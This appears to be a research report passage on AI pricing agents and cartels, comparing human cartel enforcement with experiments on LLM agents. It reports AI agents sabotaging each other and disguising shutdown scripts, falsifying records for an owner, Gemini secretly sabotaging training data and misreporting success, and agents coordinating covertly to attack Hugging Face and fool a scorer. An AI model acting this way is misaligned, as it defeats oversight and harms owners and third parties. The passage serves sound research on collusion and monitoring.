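The larger suppliers of industrial gases kept a list for each competitor of the customers they had lost to it, the customers they had won from it and the discounts its offers had forced them to give. According to Harrington, they could combine this with a list of the competitor's most attractive clients to draw up "hit lists" for retaliation. One supplier, AGA, called the policy the "balance of terror" in its documents. Suppliers could also retaliate in another country, because suitable targets were often easier to find in an aggressive competitor's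 home market.

Targeting the cheater's customers makes punishment cheaper. Suppose a firm that sells 70 units wants to punish one that sells 10. If it cuts all its prices by $1 and the cheater has to match them, the punisher loses $70 and the cheater only $10. If it offers the discount only to the cheater's customers, the cheater still loses $10 by matching it, but the punisher keeps its full margin on its own sales.

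AWA, the leader of the carbonless paper cartel, threatened the whole market. It had 30 to 35% of European sales and more than twice the capacity of any other producer. Mougeot, another member, described a meeting in October 1993 where an AWA employee said he would "personally look after" anyone who did not follow a price increase. Mougeot said AWA was strong enough to push prices down until most of its competitors were in trouble, and had shown this by crushing the company Binda in Italy. A general price war would have cost AWA a lot of money too, so Binda's example probably helped make the threat believable. However, Mougeot had a reason to stress how much pressure it was under, because it was explaining its own part in a cartel.

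Other cartels first responded to cheating by complaining. Like the makers of copper tubes, Hoechst and the Japanese producers in the sorbates cartel sometimes phoned each other when prices to important customers fell below the target, and tried to bring the price of the next large contract closer to it. Such a call does not itself penalize the cheater, but it shows that the others have noticed.

The records contain far more threats than price wars. Harrington says finding out whether members ever carried out the threats would require examining price data. Even price data might not be enough to tell, since some of the low offers in the gases cartel may have been retaliation and others may have come from overeager salesmen.

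Price wars can be rare because the threat of one is enough to stop firms from cheating, so rare price wars are not evidence of empty threats. In the worked example at the start of this report, the firms earn 6 instead of 10 once someone has cheated. If they are patient enough, this prospect deters them both, so neither ever earns 6 and the threat has no visible effect on prices.

Members sometimes tested a threat. When Chinese competitors expanded in the vitamin C market, the cartel's four members agreed to reduce their quotas, but Takeda did not follow through until the other three threatened to end the cartel. When ADM threatened a price war over lysine, Sewon gave up only part of its demand, and no price war followed.

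### How to test whether anyone would punish

Researchers can make an AI agent cheat instead of waiting for it to do so. Tran and Yu designed an audit that does this in a copy of the market. They first let two agents trade or set prices until the market settles. They then copy the whole market, including each agent's history, its notes and the random numbers that will influence its later choices. In the copy, they force one firm to cut its price by 10% for one period. Both versions then continue for several periods, and the researchers compare the other firm's prices in the two.

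Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of an agent could give different answers by chance. Giving both copies the same random numbers largely prevents this. When the researchers ran a model on their own machines without forcing a price cut, the two copies gave the same answer 94 to 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's online service, which reproduces random choices less reliably, they agreed only 23 to 45% of the time. This makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier but does not bias them.

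The measure of punishment is the fall in the other firm's price divided by the cheater's price cut. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the cheater drops to 1.63. If the other firm then charges 1.63 in the copy but still 1.81 in the original, the measure is 1.

A response above zero is not necessarily punishment. The pricing game is again that of Calvano and co-authors, with a cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.47 and a cartel price of 1.92. A seller that cares only about the current period earns most when

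(price − cost) × (1 − share) = 0.25,

where "share" is the fraction of all potential customers who buy from it, and 0.25 reflects how different the two products are. When a rival cuts its price, the seller's share falls and (1 − share) rises, so it has to accept a lower margin. With fewer customers left, it gives up less by offering them all a discount to win some others back.

By this formula, the seller's best price is 1.62 when its rival charges 1.81, and 1.54 when the rival charges 1.63. So when the rival cuts its price by 18 cents, the seller cuts its own by just under 8 cents, a response of about 0.43, even if it isn't retaliating. Tran and Yu therefore look for a response clearly above this baseline, which ranges from 0.29 to 0.44 depending on the prices and the size of the cut. They also check that the cut is unprofitable.

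To check that the audit could detect punishment, the researchers ran it on agents instructed to punish. These agents ran on the small model Qwen3-8B and were told to hold the cartel price and answer any cut with one period at the competitive price. Their response was 1.72, and the price cut lost money. The researchers also tested agents that had no reason to punish because they were told that future profits did not count.

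A further check multiplied all prices and costs by ten, as if the market had switched currency. This should make no difference to a firm with a real strategy. But in six of seven tests with prompted agents, prices moved closer to or further from the cartel level, which suggests these agents were partly reacting to the numbers themselves.

### Which agents punished

Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, punished cheating severely. They cut their prices by 1.3 times the cheater's cut, and cheating lost money. However, they cut their prices about as sharply when a rival *raised* its price. They seem to have learned to react to any departure from the usual price, which still deters cheating but would also penalise a firm that tried to lead the others to a higher price.

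Of the nine untrained language models, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating. Its response to a 10% price cut was 1.01, against a baseline of 0.37. Qwen3-32B came closest among the others, with a response of 0.51 to a price cut chosen to maximise the cheater's immediate profit. But its response was almost as large, 0.48, when it was instructed to ignore the future, so it was probably just adjusting to a cheaper competitor.

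One GPT-5.2 agent also wrote its policy in its notes: "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". At the end of the eight sessions, 9 of the 16 agents had a rule like this in their plans. In one of the two sessions with cartel-like prices, the punishment was usually brief, with both firms returning to the high price one period after the match.

The demand formula gives the profits behind this behaviour. The table sets the competitive profit at 100 per period.

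| Prices | Firm that cuts | Other firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.81 | 147 | 147 |
| One cuts to 1.63, the other stays at 1.81 | 165 | 103 |
| Both charge 1.63 | 127 | 127 |

The cheater gains 18 in the period when it cuts its price from 1.81 to 1.63. If it then returns to 1.81 just as the other firm drops to 1.63, the cheater earns 103 instead of 147, a loss of 44. The other firm earns 165, so it profits from punishing the cheater. If the cheater stays at 1.63, the other firm still does better by matching that price and earning 127 than by staying at 1.81 and earning 103.

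Matching is a credible threat because a firm has an immediate reason to do it. That also makes it poor evidence that an agent would give up money to punish someone.

Tran and Yu found that GPT-5.2 matched price cuts only when later periods counted toward its goal. They rebuilt one of the cartel-like sessions with the same prices and notes, but made only the current period count. The agent could still read the rule about matching cuts, yet its response fell to 0.40, about the baseline. The cheater lost roughly as much as before, partly because its own later prices had also changed, so Tran and Yu judged punishment by the size of the response rather than by the cheater's losses.

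This suggests a simple remedy for owners. GPT-5.2 agents that had this goal from the start charged almost exactly the competitive price. In the earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 agents told only to prefer earlier profits hardly changed their prices. Owners may therefore have to tell their agents to ignore future profit altogether, which few would want to do. However, the difference in results could also be due to the different models.

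Punishment alone did not create a cartel. Two of GPT-5.2's sessions had cartel-like prices, but two others settled at low prices, and one settled so far above the cartel price that both firms earned less than they would have by competing. Average profits were 14% above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Agents that fear a price war

Some plans written by Fish and colleagues' agents expressed concern about price wars, but this doesn't show that the agents were willing to start one. Of the 88,419 sentences the researchers collected from the plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Planting such a sentence in an agent's notes slightly raised its next price, and the effect was larger with the prompt that encouraged aggressive pricing (0.058) than with the other prompt (0.020). Agents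 given the other prompt may already have been avoiding price wars without writing about them.

To find out whether the agents also punished each other, the researchers compared each price with both firms' prices in the previous period. With the prompt that produced the highest prices, an agent charged about 0.10 more for every 1.00 that its rival's previous price was higher. With the aggressive prompt, it charged only 0.02 more. The researchers interpreted this as a system of rewards and punishments that was stronger in the market with higher prices.

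Tran and Yu repeated the calculation with agents running on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and instructed them to ignore the future. These agents had no reason to punish, but the figure was 0.21, twice that for GPT-4. Prices in an undisturbed market therefore cannot show whether Fish and colleagues' agents would have punished a cheater.

Fear of retaliation can keep prices high even if no firm would retaliate, as long as none cuts its price to find out. Fish and colleagues encouraged their agents to try different strategies, yet prices stayed high for 300 periods. Either price cuts were unprofitable, or the agents did not experiment long enough to discover that they were profitable.

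In Tran and Yu's tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and retaliated. Other agents mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses and never retaliated. When the researchers gave simulated traders a message channel, they did not threaten anyone who traded more than agreed. AWA's employee made his threat in front of the other producers, because a threat deters only those who know about it.

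### What agents learn from training

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. The reward was profit, including some of the profit from later periods. Most of the runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that initially charged far more than the cartel price and earned little.

When the model trained against copies of itself, it learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive price, regardless of what its rival did. After the researchers multiplied all prices by ten, it still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73.

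To test whether a model could learn to punish cheating, the researchers scripted a rival that undercut the cartel price by 10 to 25% in about half of all periods and charged the cartel price in the rest. If the agent started a price war, the rival would stop cheating for the next ten periods. A price war required the agent to set its price at least 0.10 below both the competitive price and the price the rival had just charged. Each war cost the agent 27% of a period's competitive profit, but an agent that responded to every price cut with a war would have earned 5% more over a 16-period session than one that matched the cuts.

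None of the models learned to do this by itself. In nine runs, Qwen3-0.6B learned to match the cheater's last price instead. The cheater usually returned to the cartel price after each cut, so an agent that copied the cut then had the lower price and profited at once.

The researchers then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The agents in the first row of the table had trained against a rival that always copied their last price and so never cut its price first.

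| Rival in training | Runs | Learned the price war | Kept prices high with a copy | Enforced those prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that copies the agent's last price | 3 | Does not apply | 3 | 0 |
| The cheater | 9 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| The cheater, with another training method | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The cheater, with other small language models | 9 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| The cheater, with price wars forced into training | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
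| The cheater, with Q-learning | 50 | 49 | 14 | 10 |

The agents in the four main runs that led to enforcement had trained only to exploit a cheater. A company might create such enforcement by accident if it trained its pricing agent against a competitor that often gave discounts, and other companies then used the same agent. In three more runs, the copies also matched price cuts, but a 10% cut still increased the cheater's profit. In the remaining two, they pushed each other's prices down to cost or below.

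The successful pairs enforced their prices only weakly. They usually charged 2.00. With the competitive profit again set at 100, a firm that cut its price by 10% gained about 40, then lost about 43 in the next period when the other firm copied the cut. If the two firms kept taking turns charging the low price, the cut lost money only at a discount factor above 0.91. Cuts of up to 5% were usually profitable even when the other firm matched them, because 2.00 is above the cartel price and both firms gain if the price falls a little. Cuts of 20% lost money.

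In a mixed market, Firm A used an agent trained against the cheater and Firm B used an agent trained against the copying rival. Both charged 2.00. When Firm B cut its price, Firm A matched the cut, and the cut lost money. Firm B ignored Firm A's price cut, so Firm A could cheat profitably.

#### Why the agents missed the price war

Agents can learn an action through reinforcement only if they try it often enough to see what it earns. In each of the nine main runs, the agent responded to about 40,000 cheats but tried a price war only 5 to 23 times. Untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, tried it in at most 1.5% of their responses, so size alone did not help. Nearly all the Q-learning programs, which tried every price at random, found the price war, but they needed about 30 times as much experience.

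Matching is also easier to find because the agent can copy a number from its prompt. The price needed for a war was not in the prompt. When the researchers added such a price, most of the trained agents opened with it, whether or not anyone had cheated.

The researchers then replaced one in ten of the agent's answers to a cheat with a price war and trained it as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs the agent learned to start price wars, and by the end it did so in 30 to 58% of its own answers. But in three of the runs, copies of the agent started them mainly in conditions like those in training, such as early in a session or after a cut from the cartel price. At the price where the copies normally settled, they responded to a 10% cut only by matching it, so the cut was profitable.

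In the fourth run, every price cut the researchers tested lost money. But this stronger deterrent also led to a price war in one of 40 sessions. Prices drifted apart even though the researchers hadn't forced any agent to cheat, and the agents kept cutting prices until they were selling at cost.

### Agents that sabotage each other

AI agents can hurt a rival by means other than price. In Anthropic's experiment, agents on a shared server had conflicting orders to rewrite the same software and did not know about each other at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

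The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down the others' programs. Some disguised their code as another agent's. One Opus 4.8 agent gave its shutdown script a name and description that made it look like a routine health monitor.

Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce eventually, unlike the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose conflicts mostly ended by force or not at all. But in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first locked the others out and later reversed this. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force faster.

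The experiment shows that agents can inflict serious harm without instructions to do so, but not that they would do it to uphold an agreement. The agents had made no agreement, and shutting down a competing program immediately helped the attacker with its own task. By contrast, a firm that punishes a cheater by cutting prices below the competitive level loses money now and recovers it only if the cheater or others keep to the agreement later.

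After a conflict, some of the newest agents apologised and removed their malicious code. These truces suggest that they might forgive a cheater rather than punish it. Forgiveness would make a cartel easier to repair after a misunderstanding, but members who expected it would risk less by cheating.

Sabotage would also be harder for competitors' agents, because rival shops normally run on separate systems. Anthropic's agents shared a server and could lock each other out. An attack on a rival's website would probably attract more attention than a price cut, and would be a crime even if the cartel remained secret. Anthropic says that behaviour in real use inspired the experiment, but gives no details of that behaviour.

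### What the audit could miss

Tran and Yu's audit forces a price cut for only one period, so an agent that ignores a single cut but retaliates against repeated ones could pass as harmless. Human cartels often behaved this way. The makers of copper tubes, for example, asked for an explanation before they considered aggressive pricing, so an audit that measured only their next price might have found no punishment.

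The pricing tests also involved only two firms. With more than two, a general price cut hurts members who kept to the agreement as well as the one that cheated, and each member would rather leave the punishing to another. The gas suppliers' lists addressed the first problem by singling out the cheater's customers, which an agent that sets one public price for everyone cannot do.

Small models may be a poor guide to what more capable ones would learn. GPT-5.2, the only model in the audit that punished without training or instructions to do so, was also among the most capable. More reasoning alone does not seem to explain why it punished, since gpt-oss-20b's response to a 10% cut was only 0.05 at the same high reasoning effort. GPT-5.2's agents also kept longer notes than most of the others, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the notes from that of the model.

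The only test of a newer model, GPT-5.5, was in the trading market, where it traded almost exactly at the competitive level. The traders without instructions to punish generally earned no more than they would have by competing, so they had no cartel profits to defend. Their failure to punish is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they had such profits.

Traders told to punish cheating did so when they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the market's total orders, random fluctuations triggered punishment so often that the traders exceeded the agreed level without anyone cheating. They also did not respond measurably to a real violation. An owner can make an agent willing to punish with a few lines of text, but the agent still needs to know whom to punish and when.

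### Grading the function

Matching a competitor's price cut is graded *done uninstructed in experiments*, because GPT-5.2 did it when given only the goal of long-run profit. Q-learning programs cut their prices by more than the cheater had. For language-model agents, a price war at their own expense is graded *done only when told or trained to*. Sabotage as a penalty for breaking an agreement is graded *not shown*.

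The sceptics are right that many agents charge high prices that nobody is enforcing. A firm that undercut these agents would keep its gains, so an authority might restore competition by encouraging a firm to do so. But agents like GPT-5.2 would soon match the firm's lower price.

Matching works best where prices are public. An agent can't match a secret discount, and a cartel needs harsher punishment to deter cheating that it detects late or only some of the time. Language-model agents have not yet adopted harsh punishment by themselves, so cartels in markets with private contracts remain much harder for them to hold together.

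## Keeping the secret, shutting out rivals and controlling staff

A cartel can fail even if all its members keep their promises. Customers may become suspicious, a company outside the cartel may take its sales, and employees who don't know about the agreement may undercut it. The cartels in Harrington's study worked hard to prevent these problems. AI agents would face the same problems in a different form, because they keep records of nearly everything they do and work for owners who can overrule them.

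### Hiding a cartel from customers

Executives of competing companies need an excuse to be in the same place. Harrington found that many cartels timed their meetings to coincide with those of a trade association. The citric acid producers usually met the evening before their association's official meeting.

Simultaneous price increases could also expose a cartel, so members often raised prices one after another. The makers of carbon brushes took turns being the first to publish a new price list, and the others followed over the next weeks or months. Sometimes they agreed on excuses to give their customers. The makers of zinc phosphate took turns supplying the customer Teknos, and at one stage they chose the same supplier three times in a row to keep Teknos from noticing the rotation.

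These delays strained the cartel. Christie's announced its fixed commission rates in March 1995, but Sotheby's did not follow until April. In the meantime, Sotheby's won a major consignment by charging the seller no commission. Christie's could not match the offer because it had already committed to a minimum of 2%. Its chief executive began to fear that Sotheby's was double-crossing him.

AI agents don't need to travel to meetings, but they have shown little sign of disguising their prices. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game matched each other's prices to the penny, and in Lee's experiment every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00. An authority could easily find such patterns in public data, although the patterns would not prove that the agents had agreed.

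### The race to confess

Leniency programmes give cartel members a reason to be the first to confess, because usually only the first can escape a fine entirely and later confessors can get only a reduced fine. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of the European truck cartel. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other manufacturers were fined €2.93 billion in 2016.

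Suppose a cartel has two members, and each will be fined 100 if an authority proves its case. If both stay silent, the chance of this is 20%. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. A member's expected fine is then:

| | Other member stays silent | Other member confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 20 | 100 |
| Confess | 0 | 50 |

Confessing always reduces the expected fine, but it also ends the cartel. If the cartel's future profits are worth 30 to each member, a member that trusts the other will stay silent, because confessing would save 20 in expected fines but lose 30 in profits. A member that expects the other to confess saves 50 by confessing too. Leniency therefore works largely by making members distrust each other.

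Members who can talk may be able to preserve that trust. Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, note that earlier studies suggest leniency discourages cartels and destabilises existing ones. But the evidence is less clear in laboratory experiments where participants can communicate freely. Agents with a chat channel would be in a similar position to those participants.

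The fine would also fall on an agent's owner. An agent told to maximise profit may ignore the risk if fines never appear in the figures it sees. But once its owner discovers the cartel, the owner has a reason to confess before the other owners do. The agents' messages would be evidence, and each competitor would have a copy, so an owner has a reason to search its logs before the others do. If the agents kept prices high only by watching each other, there would usually be nothing illegal to confess, and leniency would not help.

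#### Rewarding the agents themselves

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding agents for reporting each other's collusion. Robots and other physical agents pay a deposit when they join a shared system. An agent that reports collusion receives a reward, and those it exposes pay a penalty. The reporting agent must also put down money with its report, which it loses if the accusation is false. In simulated and physical tests, the scheme led agents to abandon collusion, and the system worked about as well as one without collusion.

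The scheme assumes that agents respond rationally to payments, and it needs an honest manager with power over all of them, which competing shops do not have. Liu and colleagues expect colluding agents to respond by demanding collateral from each other, which an informer would forfeit. An agent that could earn 30 by reporting but would lose 40 in collateral would do better to stay silent. But someone would have to hold the collateral, and competing agents have not yet been shown to make even a simple side payment.

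Punishing an agent is also harder than punishing a company. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could slightly change a penalised model and release it under a new name with a clean record.

### Reading what agents write

People in cartels tried not to leave records, but AI agents leave them as they work, in messages, private notes and often written reasoning. These records endanger a cartel if someone reads them and they reveal what the agents are doing.

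In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds of oversight on pairs of pricing agents. A simulated regulator only logged the agents' actions, asked them once to revise a price, or vetoed the price. The most effective kind depended on the model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini priced above the competitive level under all three.

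The agents' notes suggest that they understood the regulator differently. GPT-5.4 mini treated the price cap as a hard limit and stayed just below it. DeepSeek treated the cap as a target to exceed, and Claude wrote about the lower price as if it had discovered it in the market on its own. A company relying on a price cap would therefore have to test it on the model it uses, and probably again after changing models.

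Anto and Vazquez also compared the agents' private notes with their public justifications and with a form on which they declared their strategy. Some public justifications left out strategic reasoning that was in the notes, and sometimes the notes did not make the strategy clear either. The form was the most informative, but none of the three reliably showed how an agent understood the rule.

An agent's written reasoning may be accurate and still not reveal collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares what pricing agents wrote with what drove their prices. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour most closely, yet it kept prices above the competitive level. An agent could truthfully write that it was following a competitor's price to protect its margin, which would look like an ordinary business reason to someone checking for a conspiracy.

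Oversight is harder still when the agents belong to different companies. An owner can read the messages a competitor's agent sends to its own agent, but not the competitor's notes. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that no single organisation can control some of the failures that arise between agents. They add that agents may produce more activity than people can review in time, and may communicate in ways that monitors cannot detect. The overseer in the auctions of Agrawal and colleagues checked every message, but few owners would do so.

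### Would an agent report a cartel?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an agent would report a price cartel. The closest is probably *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), which gave teams of agents coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. In some teams, a scripted teammate announced in the chat that it had cheated by writing the expected answer into its code.

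About 30% of the agents in these teams mentioned the teammate's cheating in their final reports. Telling them that a human auditor read the chat made almost no difference (31% versus 29%). Most of the Claude agents reported the cheating, but no other model did so more than 20% of the time.

Even a low reporting rate could be dangerous for a cartel, since one informer is enough. If each of five members independently had a 10% chance of reporting the cartel, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41%. But copies of one model might all make the same decision, which would bring the figure closer to 10%. The agents in the experiment also gained nothing from their teammate's cheating, whereas a cartel member would have to give up its own profit and admit its own part in order to report.

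Ozer and colleagues forbade the agents to discuss their tasks in the chat, but agents that had been warned about the auditor discussed them twice as often as those that had not.

*Sticky Collusion* tests more directly whether colluding agents would lie for each other. Pairs of agents running on GPT-6-Luna had got used to accepting each other's work without the complete log that the rules required. An auditor then asked each agent whether it had received the log, and warned that its partner would lose 10 points if it said no. All 60 answers were truthful, although the agents had just accepted 50 of the 60 pieces of work without the log. A cartel of such agents might not survive a direct question from an investigator. But this was a small test of one model, and a truthful "no" took points from the partner, not from the agent answering.

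Owners who know about a cartel may find agents more willing to help hide it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), agents worked for a fictional company founder who had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

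In other runs, GPT-5.5 told the company's lawyer about the payment and warned the investors, although the founder had ordered it to stop. Lynch and colleagues point out that OpenAI's rules forbid its models from this kind of whistleblowing and call for a refusal, and that under Anthropic's rules Claude should also raise concerns or decline to continue. An agent that followed these rules would tell its owner about a cartel but would not contact the authorities. An owner who preferred the profits might then keep the cartel secret.

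Leaving a pricing strategy out of a public justification is graded *done uninstructed in experiments*, falsifying records to protect an owner *done only when told or trained to*, and keeping a cartel hidden from someone actively investigating it *not shown*.

### Competitors outside the cartel

High prices attract competitors, and some cartels worked hard to keep them out. When the Swedish company Powerpipe refused to join the heating pipe cartel, members hired away its key employees and told it to leave the German market. After Powerpipe won an important German contract anyway, the producers met in Düsseldorf in March 1995 and decided to boycott its customers and suppliers. Attacking an outsider also put the cartel's secrecy at risk, because Powerpipe complained to the European Commission.

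Other cartels paid outsiders or cut off their supplies. These examples from Harrington show what powers such measures required:

| Cartel | What members did about outsiders | Powers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin B2 | Roche bought 115 tonnes from the American producer Coors, half of Coors's capacity, and sold 43 of them to BASF | Purchasing |
| Carbon brushes | Members agreed to stop selling graphite to EKL, a German competitor, and to undercut it with every customer | Control over supplies and individual prices |
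| Carbon brushes | One member, SGL, took over EKL in 1997 | Authority to buy a company |
| Heating pipes | Members hired Powerpipe's employees and organised a boycott | Hiring and influence over other businesses |
| Sorbates | Members refused to share their technology with Chinese companies | Control over technology |
| Citric acid | Members divided up the customers they wanted to win back from Chinese suppliers | Individual prices |

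An agent that could only set prices would have few options against a newcomer. Suppose a cartel has 100 customers and earns 10 from each, but would earn only 4 from each in a price war. Even if a price war won back every customer, the cartel would earn more by tolerating the newcomer until it had lost 60 customers. By then the newcomer might be too big to drive out.

An agent with a single public price also could not target its price cuts. The vitamin B1 producers targeted theirs by matching Chinese prices for important buyers of animal feed vitamins while charging more for the grades used in food and medicine.

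An agent that could also place orders might try to buy up a newcomer's output, as Roche did. This worked better against one producer with limited capacity than against a growing industry. When Chinese companies expanded in the vitamin C market, Takeda proposed buying their output, but the other members refused. They agreed instead to cut quotas by 2.2 to 2.5%, but this did not save the cartel, even though its members had all the powers of large corporations.

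A newcomer might also charge high prices if it used a similar agent. When Keppo and colleagues increased the number of sellers from two to three, prices rose from 22% to 36% above their benchmark of 1.47. The resulting price of about 2.00 is what a cartel of three would charge under their demand formula. But all three sellers were present from the start, so the experiment does not show what would happen if one arrived later and wanted to win customers quickly.

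Idowu and colleagues cite a study of the French mobile phone market, where the three established operators had for years avoided offering cheap plans that would compete with their expensive ones. A fourth operator, Free Mobile, broke up this arrangement when it entered in 2012, and the other three launched low-cost brands to protect their market shares.

No published experiment seems to have added an outsider to a market where agents were already colluding, so joint action against outsiders is graded *not shown*. The sceptics have a strong case in markets that are easy to enter, but agents may not need this function where patents, licences or expensive factories keep newcomers out.

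### Employees who did not know

Sales staff were a problem for cartels because their job was to win customers. According to Harrington, ADM's best salesman offered a customer lysine at $1.13, and ADM fired him. The company didn't tell its sales staff about the cartel because its executives feared that someone might leave and report them. It moved pricing decisions to senior management and urged the other cartel members to do the same.

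The auction houses also centralised their prices. Sotheby's staff in Amsterdam warned that they would lose business because of the fixed commissions, but headquarters refused to change the rates. At Christie's, an executive realised that departments unable to offer lower commissions might attract sellers by promising unrealistically high sale prices. He proposed requiring three signatures for large estimates.

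The makers of isostatic graphite did the opposite and brought their salesmen to the cartel's meetings. This made the salesmen more likely to follow the agreed prices, but also meant more people could confess.

An AI agent that sets all of a company's prices does not have this problem. But if other agents or employees can still offer discounts, the pricing agent cannot fire them, and explaining why they must stop could reveal the cartel.

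### Owners who do not know

In human cartels, the people who knew about the agreement could usually overrule those who didn't. But an AI agent's owner may know nothing about the arrangement and can still overrule the agent at any time. The owner might accidentally break up a cartel by lowering the maximum price, switching to a cheaper model or ordering a clearance sale. Even a small change to the prompt could end a cartel or start one, since Fish and colleagues found that harmless-looking phrases can greatly increase or reduce collusion.

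In the earlier worked example, cheating earned a firm 8 at once and cost it 4 in every later period. If the firms are perfectly patient but the cartel ends whenever either owner changes something, cheating pays when the chance of a change is more than one in three per period. Suppose each owner has a one-in-three chance of changing something in any month. The chance that at least one of them does is then 56%, so a cartel that needs a month to react to cheating would collapse. The chance on any one day is only about 3%, so agents that react within a day could still deter each other from cheating.

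An owner that suspects collusion could also erase its agent's memory. In *Sticky Collusion*, erasing both agents' memories ended collusion with all three models tested. An auditor's message with a penalty was much less reliable. It reduced the share of episodes with collusion from 83% to 19% with GPT-6-Luna, but only from 100% to 82% with DeepSeek and to 86% with Gemini. In a price cartel, however, each owner can erase only its own agent's memory, and an agent may keep its collusive habits after its partner is replaced.

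Replacing an agent with a new one may not help customers either. In a small pricing test for the same study, agents with no memory of the market set opening prices above the cartel price. Replacing one firm's agent ended the coordination by raising prices.

An agent protecting a cartel from its own owner would have to hide the arrangement or work around the owner's instructions. Lynch and colleagues observed something similar in a simulated research project. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training run on ethical grounds, but the project leader overruled it. In 11 of 20 trials, Gemini secretly interfered with the work. In one, it replaced the data with zeros so that the training would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 trials that it might be in a test, which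 makes it harder to know what it would do in real use.

Gemini objected to the work on moral grounds, and there is no comparable evidence of an agent deceiving its owner to protect an arrangement with a competitor. Keeping owners from interrupting a cartel is therefore graded *not shown*. Gemini admitted what it had done when the project leader asked detailed questions about the run. Owners could likewise try regularly asking their pricing agents whether they have dealt with competitors and why they have not charged less.

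## Covert coordination outside markets

Agents can also coordinate against the company that runs them, even though it usually controls their messages, memories and tools. Agents at OpenAI did this for five days in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

To test how well its models could break into software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with a program to attack and a specific weakness to exploit. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found a shared internal service where they could leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on one message board between July 8 and 13. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three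 investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

Most of the agents on the board seem to have had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the answers by other means, but they believed an automated scorer would reject any answer they had not found in the intended way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, so the answers the agents already had would have earned full marks.

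These agents made the first contact themselves, which the market experiments never required. Such contact may be easy to start. In a reconstruction of the incident, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that agents began coordinating on a shared board after a single configuration line listed it. Competing companies' agents would find it harder to meet, whereas the agents at OpenAI used the same service, and about 95% of them ran on the same internal research model.

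OpenAI set up the hacking tasks as a test, so the coordination counts as *done uninstructed in experiments*. It is still stronger evidence than the market simulations, because nobody designed the test to study coordination and the agents attacked a real company.

### How the agents organised themselves

The agent that started the board was asking for help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second became the group's main coordinator.

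The coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on July 9 to 5% on July 11, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often delegated parts of the assignments they accepted. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with the coordinator.

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of any agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters, who found agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. Some volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while giving the others useful information.

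The agents also developed shared rules. HOLD meant that others should wait, VETO blocked a proposal, and each important file or project had an "owner". In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what a teammate had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

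Other agents followed the rules only in form. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it.

The rules occasionally restrained the group. When an agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a person, and the first agent dropped the idea. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) cites a controlled experiment suggesting that agents use a channel they can all see both to cheat and to try to police cheating. Driving agents into private channels could therefore remove a check on their behaviour.

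### Which cartel functions were present

The agents reached agreement easily. They had no market to divide, since one agent's success did not reduce another's chances, and most newcomers joined a project already under way. Each new agent on the board added to the work the group could do, whereas a new competitor takes sales from a cartel.

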